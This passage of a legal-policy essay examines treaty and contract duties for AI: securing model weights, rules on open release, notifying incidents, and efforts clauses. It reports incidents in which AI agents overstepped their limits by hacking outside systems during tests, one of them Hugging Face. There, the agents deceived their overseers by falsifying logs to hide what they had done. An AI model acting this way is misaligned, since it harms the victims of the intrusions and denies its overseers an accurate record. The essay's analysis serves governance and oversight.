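The treaty should therefore also forbid its parties from stealing weights themselves. That can be a fixed duty, since it concerns only the parties' own conduct, but governments might break it. In 2015 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that neither government would steal companies' secrets online for commercial gain, and American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement.

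### Five levels of security

To address how much security is enough, RAND defined five security levels according to the attackers each should withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | What it should probably withstand | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Login with more than a password, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
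| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A programme against insider threats, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | An isolated network for stored weights, eight independent layers |

SL4 and SL5 differ partly in how often states can mount the operations at each level. Leading state hackers can mount those in the SL4 row more than a hundred times a year, but even the most capable states run only a handful of the SL5 kind. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible" and thought reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

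The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about almost everything at the highest levels. Some thought that the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A tribunal deciding whether a government had taken all reasonable measures against foreign spies would have to choose between these views or form its own.

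In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of the controls needed for SL5, the highest security level. The controls are meant to stop an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They wrote the draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort that includes security engineers from frontier developers. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of choosing to.

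A fixed measure can help against an attacker whose methods nobody can predict. Under one of the draft's controls, the weights would sit in sealed enclaves with a physical limit on how fast data can leave, and an inspector could check that limit with a meter. At one megabit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 93 days to extract, even if the attacker had beaten every other defence.

A private company probably cannot meet all of SL5 on its own. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether a firm can vet its staff well enough without government involvement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that developers lack the classified intelligence about attackers that governments have. A clause that requires a firm to meet SL5 should therefore also oblige the firm's government to help. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes that the United States provide such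 help through a national programme.

Even if the weights were secure, thieves could still steal the techniques that developers use to improve their models. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) sets out five further security levels for protecting these techniques. An employee can reveal a technique in a short conversation, so a promise that none will ever leak would be even less realistic than the same promise about weights.

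### What level have developers reached?

Outsiders mostly have to guess whether a developer is keeping its promises about the security of model weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published a policy on severe risks, but the security commitments in such policies are often hard to test. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's plan to make theft "extremely difficult" for non-state attackers and eventually for states. It is hard to imagine what evidence would show that the developer had broken this promise.

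Google DeepMind's policy refers to RAND's security levels, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that it doesn't specify the measures behind them, because the company expects these to "evolve substantially". The expectation is sensible, but the omission leaves an auditor with no specific measures to check.

The estimates also vary. The critical post *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* accepts DeepMind's claim to have reached SL2 and guesses that OpenAI was slightly above that. A later essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), puts frontier companies at roughly SL3 and notes that Anthropic has adopted at least one SL4 measure. Neither estimate came from an inspection, so the difference may reflect better security or just different judgments by the writers.

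The post also shows why a developer shouldn't write its own standard. Anthropic's standard doesn't cover insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Anthropic added this exclusion just before it had to meet the standard, presumably, according to the post, because it couldn't meet the old one. Anthropic may have had a better reason, but a treaty that required developers to meet their own standards would have allowed the change.

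### Turning care into a test

If the treaty says "reach SL3" instead of "take all reasonable steps", an inspector can check a state's security against the SL3 list and record what is missing. SL3 then serves as a precursor result, which a state can fail to achieve before any weights are stolen.

A treaty that says only "SL3" would still be ambiguous, because RAND gives each level both a purpose and a list of measures. A company might have every measure on the list and remain vulnerable to a criminal gang, or lack two of them and be safe. RAND also warns that its lists are not a "compliance regime", so the treaty would have to make a list binding and say who may change it.

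Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, found both approaches in American industry. Rules for chemical facilities set 18 security goals and let each facility decide how to meet them. This flexibility suits a university that stores dangerous chemicals, since locking one building is more practical than fencing the campus. The payment card industry requires a detailed list of controls, but a company may replace one if it shows that the substitute achieves the same purpose. The card industry's approach seems better for model weights because it gives inspectors something definite to check and still leaves room for better technology.

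*AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that the US standards agency write voluntary security standards for AI, with levels based on the class of attacker. A treaty could later make such standards binding by referring to them.

A certificate that a company has reached a security level is only as reliable as the checks behind it. The US Defense Department once let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity, and audits in 2019 found that some lacked basic controls, such as requiring more than a password to log in. Outside testing can fail too. Mitch and colleagues cite research that found some automated scanners used in the payment card industry missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious security holes received certificates.

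Certificates also go out of date. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and want findings to lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. They describe four levels of confidence that an audit could provide. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. The top two levels aren't yet feasible, so for now a certificate depends partly on what the company chose to show.

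Finally, no tester can rehearse the attack that SL5 is supposed to withstand, because that attack would take a thousand experts and perhaps a billion dollars. If a small team of testers gets in, the company has failed, but if it can't, a foreign intelligence service still might. Because even SL5 is meant to stop only "most" such operations, a later theft doesn't prove that the certificate was wrong.

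### How states promise to guard nuclear material

The closest treaty model is the 1980 Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. It covers material often held by companies, such as power station operators, and makes governments responsible for seeing that someone guards it.

The original convention mostly concerned international transport. Article 3 requires each state to take "appropriate steps" to ensure "as far as practicable" that material on its territory has the protection described in an annex. The wording is soft, but the annex is fairly specific. It puts two kilograms of plutonium, for example, in the strictest category. If a carrier stores the plutonium during a journey, guards must watch it, and only people the authorities consider trustworthy may go near it. Article 3 is much like a promise to reach level N as far as practicable.

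In 2005 the parties agreed to extend the convention to nuclear material and facilities within their own borders. According to the IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2021), the change took effect on 8 May 2016, nearly eleven years later. The new Article 2A imposes an obligation of conduct, requiring each state to "establish, implement and maintain an appropriate physical protection regime" that aims to protect against theft.

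Article 2A also contains fixed duties. Each state must have a legal framework for protecting the material and must name an authority to implement it. States must also apply twelve principles, but only "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". One is that the licence holder, usually the operator, has the main responsibility for security. Another is that the state should base protection on its current assessment of the threat, so the standard should rise as thieves become more capable.

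The amendment didn't extend the annex's detailed levels to domestic storage. Governments accepted specific rules for cargo that crosses borders, but kept more discretion over what they store at home. They would probably want the same discretion over their frontier developers, whose data centres are fixed sites, more like domestic storage than cargo.

The convention's checks on compliance are weak. Each party must inform the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) of the laws that put the convention into effect. The amendment also called for a review conference after five years, which took place in 2022. A majority of parties can request further conferences at intervals of at least five years. The IAEA sends experts to examine a country's nuclear security only if the country invites them. A state could therefore report a strong law but guard its nuclear material poorly without any outsider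 finding out.

States' reticence is understandable because a public report on the guards' weaknesses would help thieves. A public report on weaknesses in the security of model weights would do the same. Under an AI agreement, a small group of cleared testers could see the details and tell the other parties only whether the company passed.

The comparison has limits. A careful operator can detect stolen plutonium by counting what is left, but that doesn't work for a copied file because the original is still there. The convention also excludes military material, and an AI treaty that copied this exclusion would leave out some of the models that foreign spies want most.

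### "Adequate" security in European law

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies directly to companies. A provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk must "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The cybersecurity duty is an obligation of conduct, even though "ensure" suggests one of result, because "adequate" sets a standard of care, as it does in the EU's privacy law.

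A code of practice from July 2025 makes the duty more specific. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show compliance. Companies that don't sign have to prove that their own methods are adequate. The code requires a "state-of-the-art" safety and security framework, defined as one that goes beyond best practice (METR, 2025). A company can therefore fall behind this standard without changing anything, if others improve.

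Under the code's security commitment, a company must name the attackers it intends to protect the model against, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. Protection against these two groups roughly corresponds to RAND's SL3. The company must also adopt a list of measures, such as a register of every device that holds the weights, encryption, and independent security reviews, though it may substitute others that achieve the same aims. An inspector can check whether the register exists, but whether the whole system is "adequate" for a model that a foreign government badly wants is still a matter of judgement.

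The code also exempts a company from the security commitment if its model is less capable than one that anybody can already download. The duty to guard a model ends when the company publishes its weights.

### When the developer gives the weights away

A rule against theft doesn't apply to deliberate release, because the owner has given permission. RUSI (2026) defines open models as those whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. RAND points out that securing particular copies of such a model no longer has any value. Under an agreement that only banned theft, a state could be punished if a dangerous model was stolen from one of its companies, but not if the company published the same model's weights.

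Open release lets researchers examine a model, and it lets small firms and poorer countries use the model without asking its owner. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers the risks of stolen weights similar to those of openly released ones, except that a stolen model may lack safeguards the developer would have added before release. So if a model is dangerous enough that its weights must be protected from theft, its developer shouldn't be free to publish them.

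A fixed rule is fairer for publication than for theft, because the developer chooses whether to publish, while a thief may outwit the developer. A breach is also easy to prove, because anyone can download the file. The hard part is deciding which models the rule should cover.

Europe's exception for models weaker than a published one seems sensible, since a thief would gain little by stealing them. But it lets the least cautious developer in the world lower everybody else's obligations, because once a company outside the agreement releases a powerful model, developers inside it no longer have to protect weaker ones. A treaty could avoid this by letting a technical body decide when the exception applies. That body might find that an unpublished model, though weaker overall, is still more dangerous than the published one in a field such as biology.

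### A model clause on weights

In the clause below, a "covered model" is one that the agreement's technical body has listed as too dangerous to spread freely. The clause initially requires SL3, which developers may already be close to meeting. Requiring SL5 now would put every party in breach or, more likely, lead testers to certify weaker security as SL5. Paragraph 4 reverses the burden of proof after a theft. The clause on incidents should set out what a party must do once it discovers a theft.

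1. No Party shall copy the weights of a covered model without the owner's permission, or help anyone else to do so. A Party that breaks this rule may not bring a complaint about the resulting loss.
2. Each Party shall ensure that everyone on its territory who holds the weights of a covered model keeps a register of all copies, encrypts them in storage and in transit, vets everyone with access, requires two people to approve each transfer, and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. The holder may replace a control if independent testers confirm that the substitute protects at least as well.
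3. Each Party shall ensure that these holders meet the technical body's published list of SL3 controls, or of a higher level if that body requires it for the model. Independent testers shall check this every year and after any major change to the system. It is no defence to a breach of this paragraph or paragraph 2 that the Party took care.
4. Each Party shall also take all other measures available to it to prevent unauthorised copies, including sharing intelligence about likely attackers with the holders. A certificate under paragraph 3 does not by itself fulfil this duty. If an unauthorised copy leaves a holder's systems, the Party must prove that it complied with paragraphs 2 to 4.
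5. Each Party shall ensure that no one on its territory publishes the weights of a covered model unless the technical body has first removed the model from its list. It is no defence that the Party took care. Paragraphs 2 to 4 cease to apply to a model after its removal.

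## Which incident duties can be fixed, and which depend on circumstances?

A party that discovers that model weights have been stolen, or that an AI system has broken out of a test, must notify other governments, preserve the evidence, contain the damage and perhaps assist the victims. A state can guarantee some of these tasks but can only attempt the others, a difference that a single promise to respond effectively would obscure.

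Notification is the easiest incident duty to guarantee. Once a ministry knows of an incident, it can send a message whatever a thief or the AI system does next, and the timestamp proves whether it met the deadline. A lawyer's duty to file on time is fixed for the same reason. But the treaty should require only what the ministry knows at the time. If it required the cause within 24 hours, honest governments would have to guess or miss the deadline.

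A state can also guarantee to preserve evidence if someone was already recording it, so the duty has to begin with routine record-keeping before an incident. Preserving evidence can conflict with containment. Switching off a computer usually wipes its working memory, but leaving it on long enough to copy that memory gives an intruder more time. A fixed duty to preserve evidence therefore needs an exception for emergencies.

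Whether a government can contain an incident depends on how far it has already spread, and no government can recall model weights that strangers have already downloaded. A treaty could fix a single step, such as disconnecting the AI system within an hour, but that isn't always the right step. It would do little harm in the middle of a test, but if hospitals rely on the system, disconnecting it could do more damage than the original fault.

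Detection is at least as hard to promise, because a state can't know what it has missed. Drafters can set fixed duties for the means of detection, such as keeping logs and having a duty officer who answers the phone at night, but not for its success.

Any state can answer a request for assistance, but whether it can help depends on what it has to spare. The IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) requires a state that receives a request to decide promptly whether it can help and to tell the requesting state, but doesn't require it to help.

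A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on reducing the risk of nuclear war includes both kinds of duty in one article. Each country has a fixed duty to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and so risk starting a war. The country that owns the weapon must also "make every effort" to render it harmless, and what that requires depends on the circumstances.

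### Reactors and epidemics

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout and Swedish diplomats started asking questions. Five months later, the IAEA's member states adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The convention has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's page on it.

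The International Health Regulations, which the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted in their present form in 2005, serve a similar purpose for disease outbreaks. They bind nearly every country.

| | Nuclear convention | Health regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An accident that has caused or may cause a radioactive release across a border, which could matter for another state's safety | An event that meets at least two of four tests: serious, unusual, likely to spread abroad, likely to lead to travel or trade restrictions. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always count |
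| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after the state has assessed the event |
| Content | Time, place, cause, size and likely path of the release, as far as the state knows them | Laboratory results, cases, deaths and measures taken, as far as the state knows them |
| Detection | No general duty | "Core capacities" for surveillance and response, originally due by June 2012 |

The duty to report nuclear accidents is fixed and covers accidents involving private operators as well as state ones, but nobody can say exactly when a notice becomes late. A delay like the one after Chernobyl in 1986 would surely be a breach, but a tribunal would have to decide whether a six-hour delay was one. Read literally, the duty arises when the accident happens, not when the government learns of it. A tribunal would be very unlikely to blame a state for failing to report an accident that nobody had noticed, but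 the text doesn't settle the point.

The health regulations set a 24-hour limit, but it is less strict than it looks because it starts only after the state has assessed the event. A separate rule allows 48 hours to assess urgent reports, and an official who wants more time can go on assessing. The two treaties show that the trigger matters as much as the deadline, since a government can notify the WHO a week after the first strange case and still claim to have met the 24-hour limit.

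Both treaties have a mixed record. In October 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected the radioactive isotope ruthenium-106. Russia set up a commission with members from six other countries, but the commission could not identify the source, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Many scientists suspected a reprocessing plant in the Urals, but Russia denied that the plant was responsible. Without a source, nobody could show which state had owed a notice. Even the state where the release occurred might have said that it owed none, because the levels over Europe were too low to endanger health and so arguably had no safety significance for other states.

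Failures to comply with the health regulations have been clearer. On 1 January 2020 the WHO asked China about a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan that it had learned of from published reports. The regulations require at least an acknowledgement within 24 hours, but Chinese officials supplied information on 3 January. The delay was easy to measure, but the regulations contain no penalty for it.

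States also have reasons not to report incidents. South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, and within days dozens of governments had restricted travel from southern Africa. A treaty meant to encourage early notices has to protect the governments that send them.

The attempt to make detection a fixed duty was the least successful. By 2014, after a first round of extensions, only 64 states, about a third of those bound, had told the WHO that they had built their core capacities. Laboratories and trained staff cost a great deal, and setting a deadline in a treaty doesn't provide the money. An AI agreement would do better to fix duties that every party can afford, such as the nuclear convention's requirement that each state name a point of contact that is "available continuously".

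If a state breaks the nuclear convention, its neighbours may be unable to bring a case against it. Article 11 sends disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice if a year of consultation fails, but it lets states opt out. The IAEA's list of reservations shows that Bahrain, among others, did so. An AI agreement with the same opt-out could set a clear deadline that no court ever applies.

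### Three dates in July

The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* recounts that a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents hacked into the AI infrastructure company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that the agents tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs.

The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August. The table shows when OpenAI would have had to report under different rules.

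| The clock starts when | Start | 24-hour notice due | 15-day notice due |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack begins | 11 July | 12 July | 26 July |
| The firm should have known (if the victim's disclosure was enough) | 16 July | 17 July | 31 July |
| The firm knows | 20 July | 21 July | 4 August |

If a 24-hour notice period starts when the incident begins, the notice falls due while the attack is still going on, and OpenAI would have missed the deadline by more than a week without realising. Such a rule punishes slow detection, which has some appeal because it gives developers a reason to watch their agents closely. But a firm that discovers an old incident is already in breach, so it may decide to say nothing.

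A clock that starts at knowledge avoids this problem, and OpenAI could easily have met it. But a firm can postpone knowing. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had *likely* done it. A less forthcoming company could insist that it knew nothing until its lawyers finished a full investigation, so the clock should start at reasonable suspicion.

Hugging Face and OpenAI could disagree about when OpenAI should have known. Hugging Face could argue that a company testing the hacking abilities of hundreds of agents ought to check its own records as soon as it hears of a major intrusion in the same week. OpenAI could reply that companies often announce intrusions, and that the logs were false. A tribunal would have to decide what a careful developer would have done, so a "should have known" trigger brings due diligence back into a duty that was supposed to be fixed. One solution is to make the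 check itself a fixed duty with its own deadline.

None of these deadlines binds a government until it learns of the incident. A treaty therefore needs two deadlines, one for the firm to tell its ministry and another for the ministry to tell other states. It also has to specify which incidents concern other states. OpenAI and Hugging Face are both based in the United States, so a clause limited to cross-border attacks might not have covered the July attack, though it would have covered the later case in which an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health portal. The nuclear convention's wording works better because it includes accidents that *may* affect another state. It would probably have covered the July attack, since developers worldwide download models from Hugging Face.

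### A deadline that never starts

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, already sets deadlines for reporting "critical safety incidents". According to Mayer Brown (2025), a developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

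A committee analysis for the California State Assembly described the longer deadline differently, as 15 days "of the incident". The two readings differ by only nine days for the July attack, but if a theft of weights went unnoticed for a year, the committee's version would put the developer in breach about fifty weeks before it discovered the theft.

But the July attack probably never started either clock. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds of critical safety incident:

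- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury

A catastrophic risk involves the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Institute for Law & AI judges that the Hugging Face breach likely fell below this threshold.

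The result is odd because the law's drafters had this sort of behaviour in mind. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), the definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight". The agents' conduct arguably fitted that description, but the damage was too small to qualify.

In a fourth kind of incident, a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. This kind doesn't require an injury, and falsified logs seem like a good example. But the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show a "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could contest that last condition in particular. The Institute's view seems right on balance, though the case is closer for this kind of incident than for the others.

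Even if a report had been due, it would have given California little information. The Institute notes that a report need only include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The developer doesn't have to hand over its logs. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* criticizes the law because developers need not act on a risk until after it has done harm, which leaves employees with the moral burden of warning anyone. SB 53 sets a clear deadline and a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but neither seems to have applied in the law's first major test.

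There is a reasonable case for a high reporting threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models behaved in ways that outside evaluators would consider problematic, according to an Axios report that the Institute cites. If developers had to report each one within a day, officials could easily overlook an important one.

However, a trigger can be selective without requiring casualties. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy whom VOA interviewed, suggests that governments might notify each other when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to concentrate on incidents that do major physical or economic damage, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close.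 Apart from the cross-border element, the July attack fits Triolo's trigger, but it probably doesn't fit Chan's. The same is true of the four cases that Anthropic disclosed and the hacks of three companies by Google's Gemini in May, all of which happened during testing. A ministry could handle a list this short, and these incidents are useful as warnings because nobody died in them.

### Does the US–China channel create a duty?

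The American and Chinese governments have discussed an emergency line for AI since 2023. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that talks in Switzerland in 2024 went badly. The Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Interest revived in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed officials in both capitals.

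On 20 September, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal did not include chip export controls. Five days later, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced that the two countries had "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes this statement and the almost identical Chinese version, which refers to "AI incidents" instead.

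This probably doesn't bind anyone. International law doesn't require a binding agreement to take a particular form, and in 1994 the International Court of Justice treated the signed minutes of a meeting between Qatar and Bahrain as a treaty. But two press statements that use different names for the subject are weaker evidence that the governments meant to take on a legal duty.

If it does bind them, they must create a channel, which is an obligation of result with no deadline. Neither statement requires either government to report anything through the channel, or to answer. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the deal, pointed out that the White House had not said which incidents would justify using the channel or what information the two sides would share.

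Later statements have added little. On 3 October, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the system as something Washington was going to propose. On 10 November, Bessent described the channel as a direct line for the two countries to warn each other about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That sounds more like a duty to notify, but it is one government's description of the deal, given in a speech.

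The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi Jinping called for more communication and coordination on AI safety risks (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Bessent reported that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*). As of late November, neither government appears to have announced that the incident channel was working.

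A hotline can be useful even without a duty to use it. Washington and Moscow set up theirs in 1963 and agreed on a duty to report nuclear accidents only eight years later, so a hotline may be a first step towards such a duty. But the other side may not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call requested by the Pentagon.

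Triolo thinks both governments would first need domestic rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents, and would then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. The July attack supports him on the first point. If the United States had owed China a notice that month, its main domestic source of information would have been a California law that probably didn't require OpenAI to report anything.

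### A model clause on incidents

The clause below defines an incident mainly by what the AI system or thief did, so that notice doesn't have to wait for harm. Its duties on notice and evidence are fixed, while those on detection and containment depend on the means available. Under paragraph 2, OpenAI would have had to check its records by 18 July and report any suspicion by 19 July. Other governments would have heard by 20 July, the day OpenAI actually reached its conclusion. These dates assume the check would have worked despite the falsified logs. Paragraph 4 therefore requires logs that an AI system can't change.

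1. A reportable incident occurs when a frontier developer's AI system enters an outside computer system without permission or escapes its developer's control, or when an unauthorised copy of a covered model's weights leaves its holder's systems. These incidents are reportable even if no harm follows. An incident is also reportable if such an AI system causes death, serious injury or the failure of an essential service.
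2. Each Party shall have a law in force that requires developers and holders of weights to report to its authorities within 24 hours of having reasonable grounds to suspect a reportable incident. The law shall also require them to check their records within 48 hours of any credible warning or published report of an attack that their systems might have carried out. The Party shall use all means reasonably available to it to enforce this law.
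3. A Party that has reasonable grounds to suspect a reportable incident shall, within 24 hours, notify every other Party that the incident has affected or may affect. The notice shall give the time, the systems involved, the known effects and the steps taken, as far as the Party knows them. The Party shall update it every 72 hours until the incident ends. It is no defence that the Party took care or was still investigating.
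4. Each Party shall ensure that developers log the actions of their AI systems where those systems cannot alter the record, and keep the logs for at least a year. Once anyone responsible suspects an incident, no one may delete or change the relevant records. A missing record is a breach regardless of the care taken, unless saving it would have delayed action against an immediate danger to life.
5. Each Party shall use all means reasonably available to it to detect and contain reportable incidents, including ordering a developer to shut a system down. A Party that receives a request for help shall answer within 24 hours and give the help it reasonably can.
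6. A notice is not an admission of breach, and no Party shall impose sanctions because of a notice alone. The Parties shall keep confidential whatever the sender marks as confidential.

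## How do contracts with AI firms express the same choice?

A government that promises to report incidents, guard model weights or stop large training runs needs companies to do most of the work. It can bind them by law or negotiate contracts with them. Chip suppliers and cloud providers also make security promises to each other. Contract lawyers have distinguished promises to make an effort from promises to achieve a result since Demogue's time, and contract disputes reach a judge far more often than treaty disputes do.

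### A promise about chips

The UNIDROIT Principles of International Commercial Contracts, from an intergovernmental institute in Rome, are model rules that companies can choose to govern a contract. Article 5.1.4, which UNILEX's *Selected Bibliography by Article* reproduces, distinguishes a duty to achieve a specific result from a duty of best efforts. A duty of best efforts requires only the efforts a reasonable person of the same kind would make in the same circumstances, which is less than the word "best" suggests.

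Contracts often leave it unclear whether a party owes an obligation of conduct or one of result. Article 5.1.5, also in UNILEX, lists four factors for deciding: the wording, the price and other terms, the normal risk of failure, and the other party's ability to influence performance.

Suppose a cloud provider buys 10,000 advanced chips and promises the supplier that it will "keep them from" anyone on an American list of barred users. The provider runs its usual checks on a shell company with clean papers, finds nothing, and rents it 1,000 of the chips for twelve days. The real customer turns out to be a barred laboratory.

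The words "keep from" don't settle whether the provider is in breach, because they could require either a result or an effort. "Shall ensure that no barred user has access" would point to a result, while "shall take reasonable steps to prevent access" would point to an effort. It is harder for the provider than for a government to argue that a strict verb only means "try", because the provider runs the machines itself.

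The price and other terms might help show whether the provider promised conduct or a result. If the supplier gave a large discount in return for the promise, it probably expected a guaranteed result. A fixed sum payable for every barred user who gains access, whatever the reason, also suggests an obligation of result. Three pages of required identity checks suggest that the provider promised to carry out those checks.

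The risk of failure depends on how a barred user might gain access to the chips. The provider can fairly easily stop anyone from carrying them out of the building by locking the doors and checking serial numbers. Detecting that a shell company on another continent is renting them for a barred user is much harder. A tribunal could reasonably read the same three words as an obligation of result for physical removal and an obligation of conduct for disguised customers.

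As for influence, the US government writes the list and may know which shell companies belong to whom. If the provider asked the supplier about this customer, and the supplier could have passed the question to the government but didn't, it would be harsh to hold the provider to a guarantee. The provider would probably win on these facts, unless its usual checks were worse than those of similar firms. But the four factors have no fixed weights and aren't exhaustive, so a supplier that wants a guarantee should say so in the contract.

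### Endeavours in England, efforts in America

English contracts use the term "endeavours" and usually leave its meaning to the courts. In *What the AstraZeneca agreement actually says*, Green (2021) recalls catching a leading law firm trying to define "best endeavours" as the less demanding "reasonable endeavours".

The usual starting point for the difference between reasonable and best endeavours is *Rhodia v Huntsman*, a 2007 High Court case about the sale of a chemicals business. The judge thought that a party bound to use reasonable endeavours probably has to take only one reasonable course, while a party bound to use best endeavours has to take all of them. A cloud provider that checked company registers but never asked who was paying the bill might have used reasonable endeavours but not best endeavours.

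A promise to use best endeavours can also require a party to lose money. In *Jet2 v Blackpool Airport* (2012), an airport had promised to use its best endeavours to promote an airline's low-cost flights. It later refused to handle flights outside its normal opening hours because staying open late lost money. The Court of Appeal held that this refusal broke the promise. One of the three judges dissented because he saw no objective standard for measuring such a duty, and his objection would apply to many AI safety clauses.

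American courts have reached similar results with contracts that promise "efforts". In *Bloor v. Falstaff* (1979), a brewer bought the Ballantine beer brand and promised its best efforts to keep sales high, since the seller earned a royalty on each barrel. The brewer then cut advertising sharply and let sales collapse, while its own finances improved. A federal appeals court in New York held that the brewer didn't have to bankrupt itself for Ballantine, but couldn't consider only its own profit.

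The distinction between "reasonable best efforts" and "commercially reasonable efforts" may matter less than the lawyers who negotiate it at length hope. In *Williams v. Energy Transfer* (2017), a pipeline company had agreed to a merger contract that used both phrases, then withdrew when its tax lawyers declined to give an opinion that the deal required. Delaware's Supreme Court read both phrases as requiring the company to take all reasonable steps. It still ruled for the company, because the trial judge had found that more effort wouldn't have changed the lawyers' minds.

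Both American courts were willing to shift part of the burden of proof. Once the seller of Ballantine showed that the brewer didn't care about sales, the brewer had to prove that it could have done nothing significant without financial disaster. In the Delaware case, the majority accepted that a party who breaks a promise of effort must show that the breach made no material difference. That rule would have helped Bosnia's claim for compensation over Srebrenica.

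### AstraZeneca and the missing doses

The European Commission's dispute with AstraZeneca is a good guide to how an efforts clause might work against an AI firm. The vaccine was new and scarce, and several governments wanted it at once.

On 27 August 2020 the European Commission, acting for the EU's member states, agreed to buy 300 million doses of a COVID-19 vaccine from AstraZeneca while it was still in trials. AstraZeneca would supply the doses at cost, and the Commission would pay €336 million in advance. The full price is blacked out in the published contract, but a Belgian minister briefly made it public that December as €1.78 a dose.

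The main clause of the European Commission's *Advance Purchase Agreement* (2020) required AstraZeneca to use its "Best Reasonable Efforts" to make the vaccine doses in the EU and deliver them. The agreement defined this as the effort that a company of similar size, infrastructure and resources would make, taking into account the urgent need to end a pandemic, as well as safety and efficacy.

AstraZeneca announced in January 2021 that it would deliver fewer doses to the EU than planned. It delivered 30.2 million in the first quarter, and the EU wanted 120 million by the end of June, according to Brabners' *EU vs AstraZeneca* (2021). HCR Law's *Best reasonable efforts* quotes the company's chief executive, Pascal Soriot: "Our contract is not a contractual commitment. It's a best effort." He was wrong to say the contract was not a commitment, since a promise of effort is still a commitment.

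He had a better argument on the second. AstraZeneca's factories had real production problems, and a supplier selling a new vaccine at cost price would avoid guaranteeing quantities. JD Supra's *Best Reasonable Efforts to end a global pandemic* explains that the Commission had to prove carelessness because Belgian law governed the contract.

The Commission replied that AstraZeneca had vaccine but was sending it elsewhere. According to EU Reporter, it argued that the efforts clause excused a lack of capacity but not the diversion of capacity. AstraZeneca had given Britain priority for 100 million doses, and Soriot thought this was fair because Britain had signed first. But the EU contract included British factories among the sites AstraZeneca should use, and the company had warranted that no other obligation would interfere with this one.

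That warranty was a fixed promise in a contract about effort. AstraZeneca could miss a delivery without breach if it had tried hard enough, but a conflicting contract would make the warranty false however hard it tried. The vaccine maker CureVac protected itself better, because its contract with the Commission listed commitments to other buyers among the circumstances that might excuse a delay.

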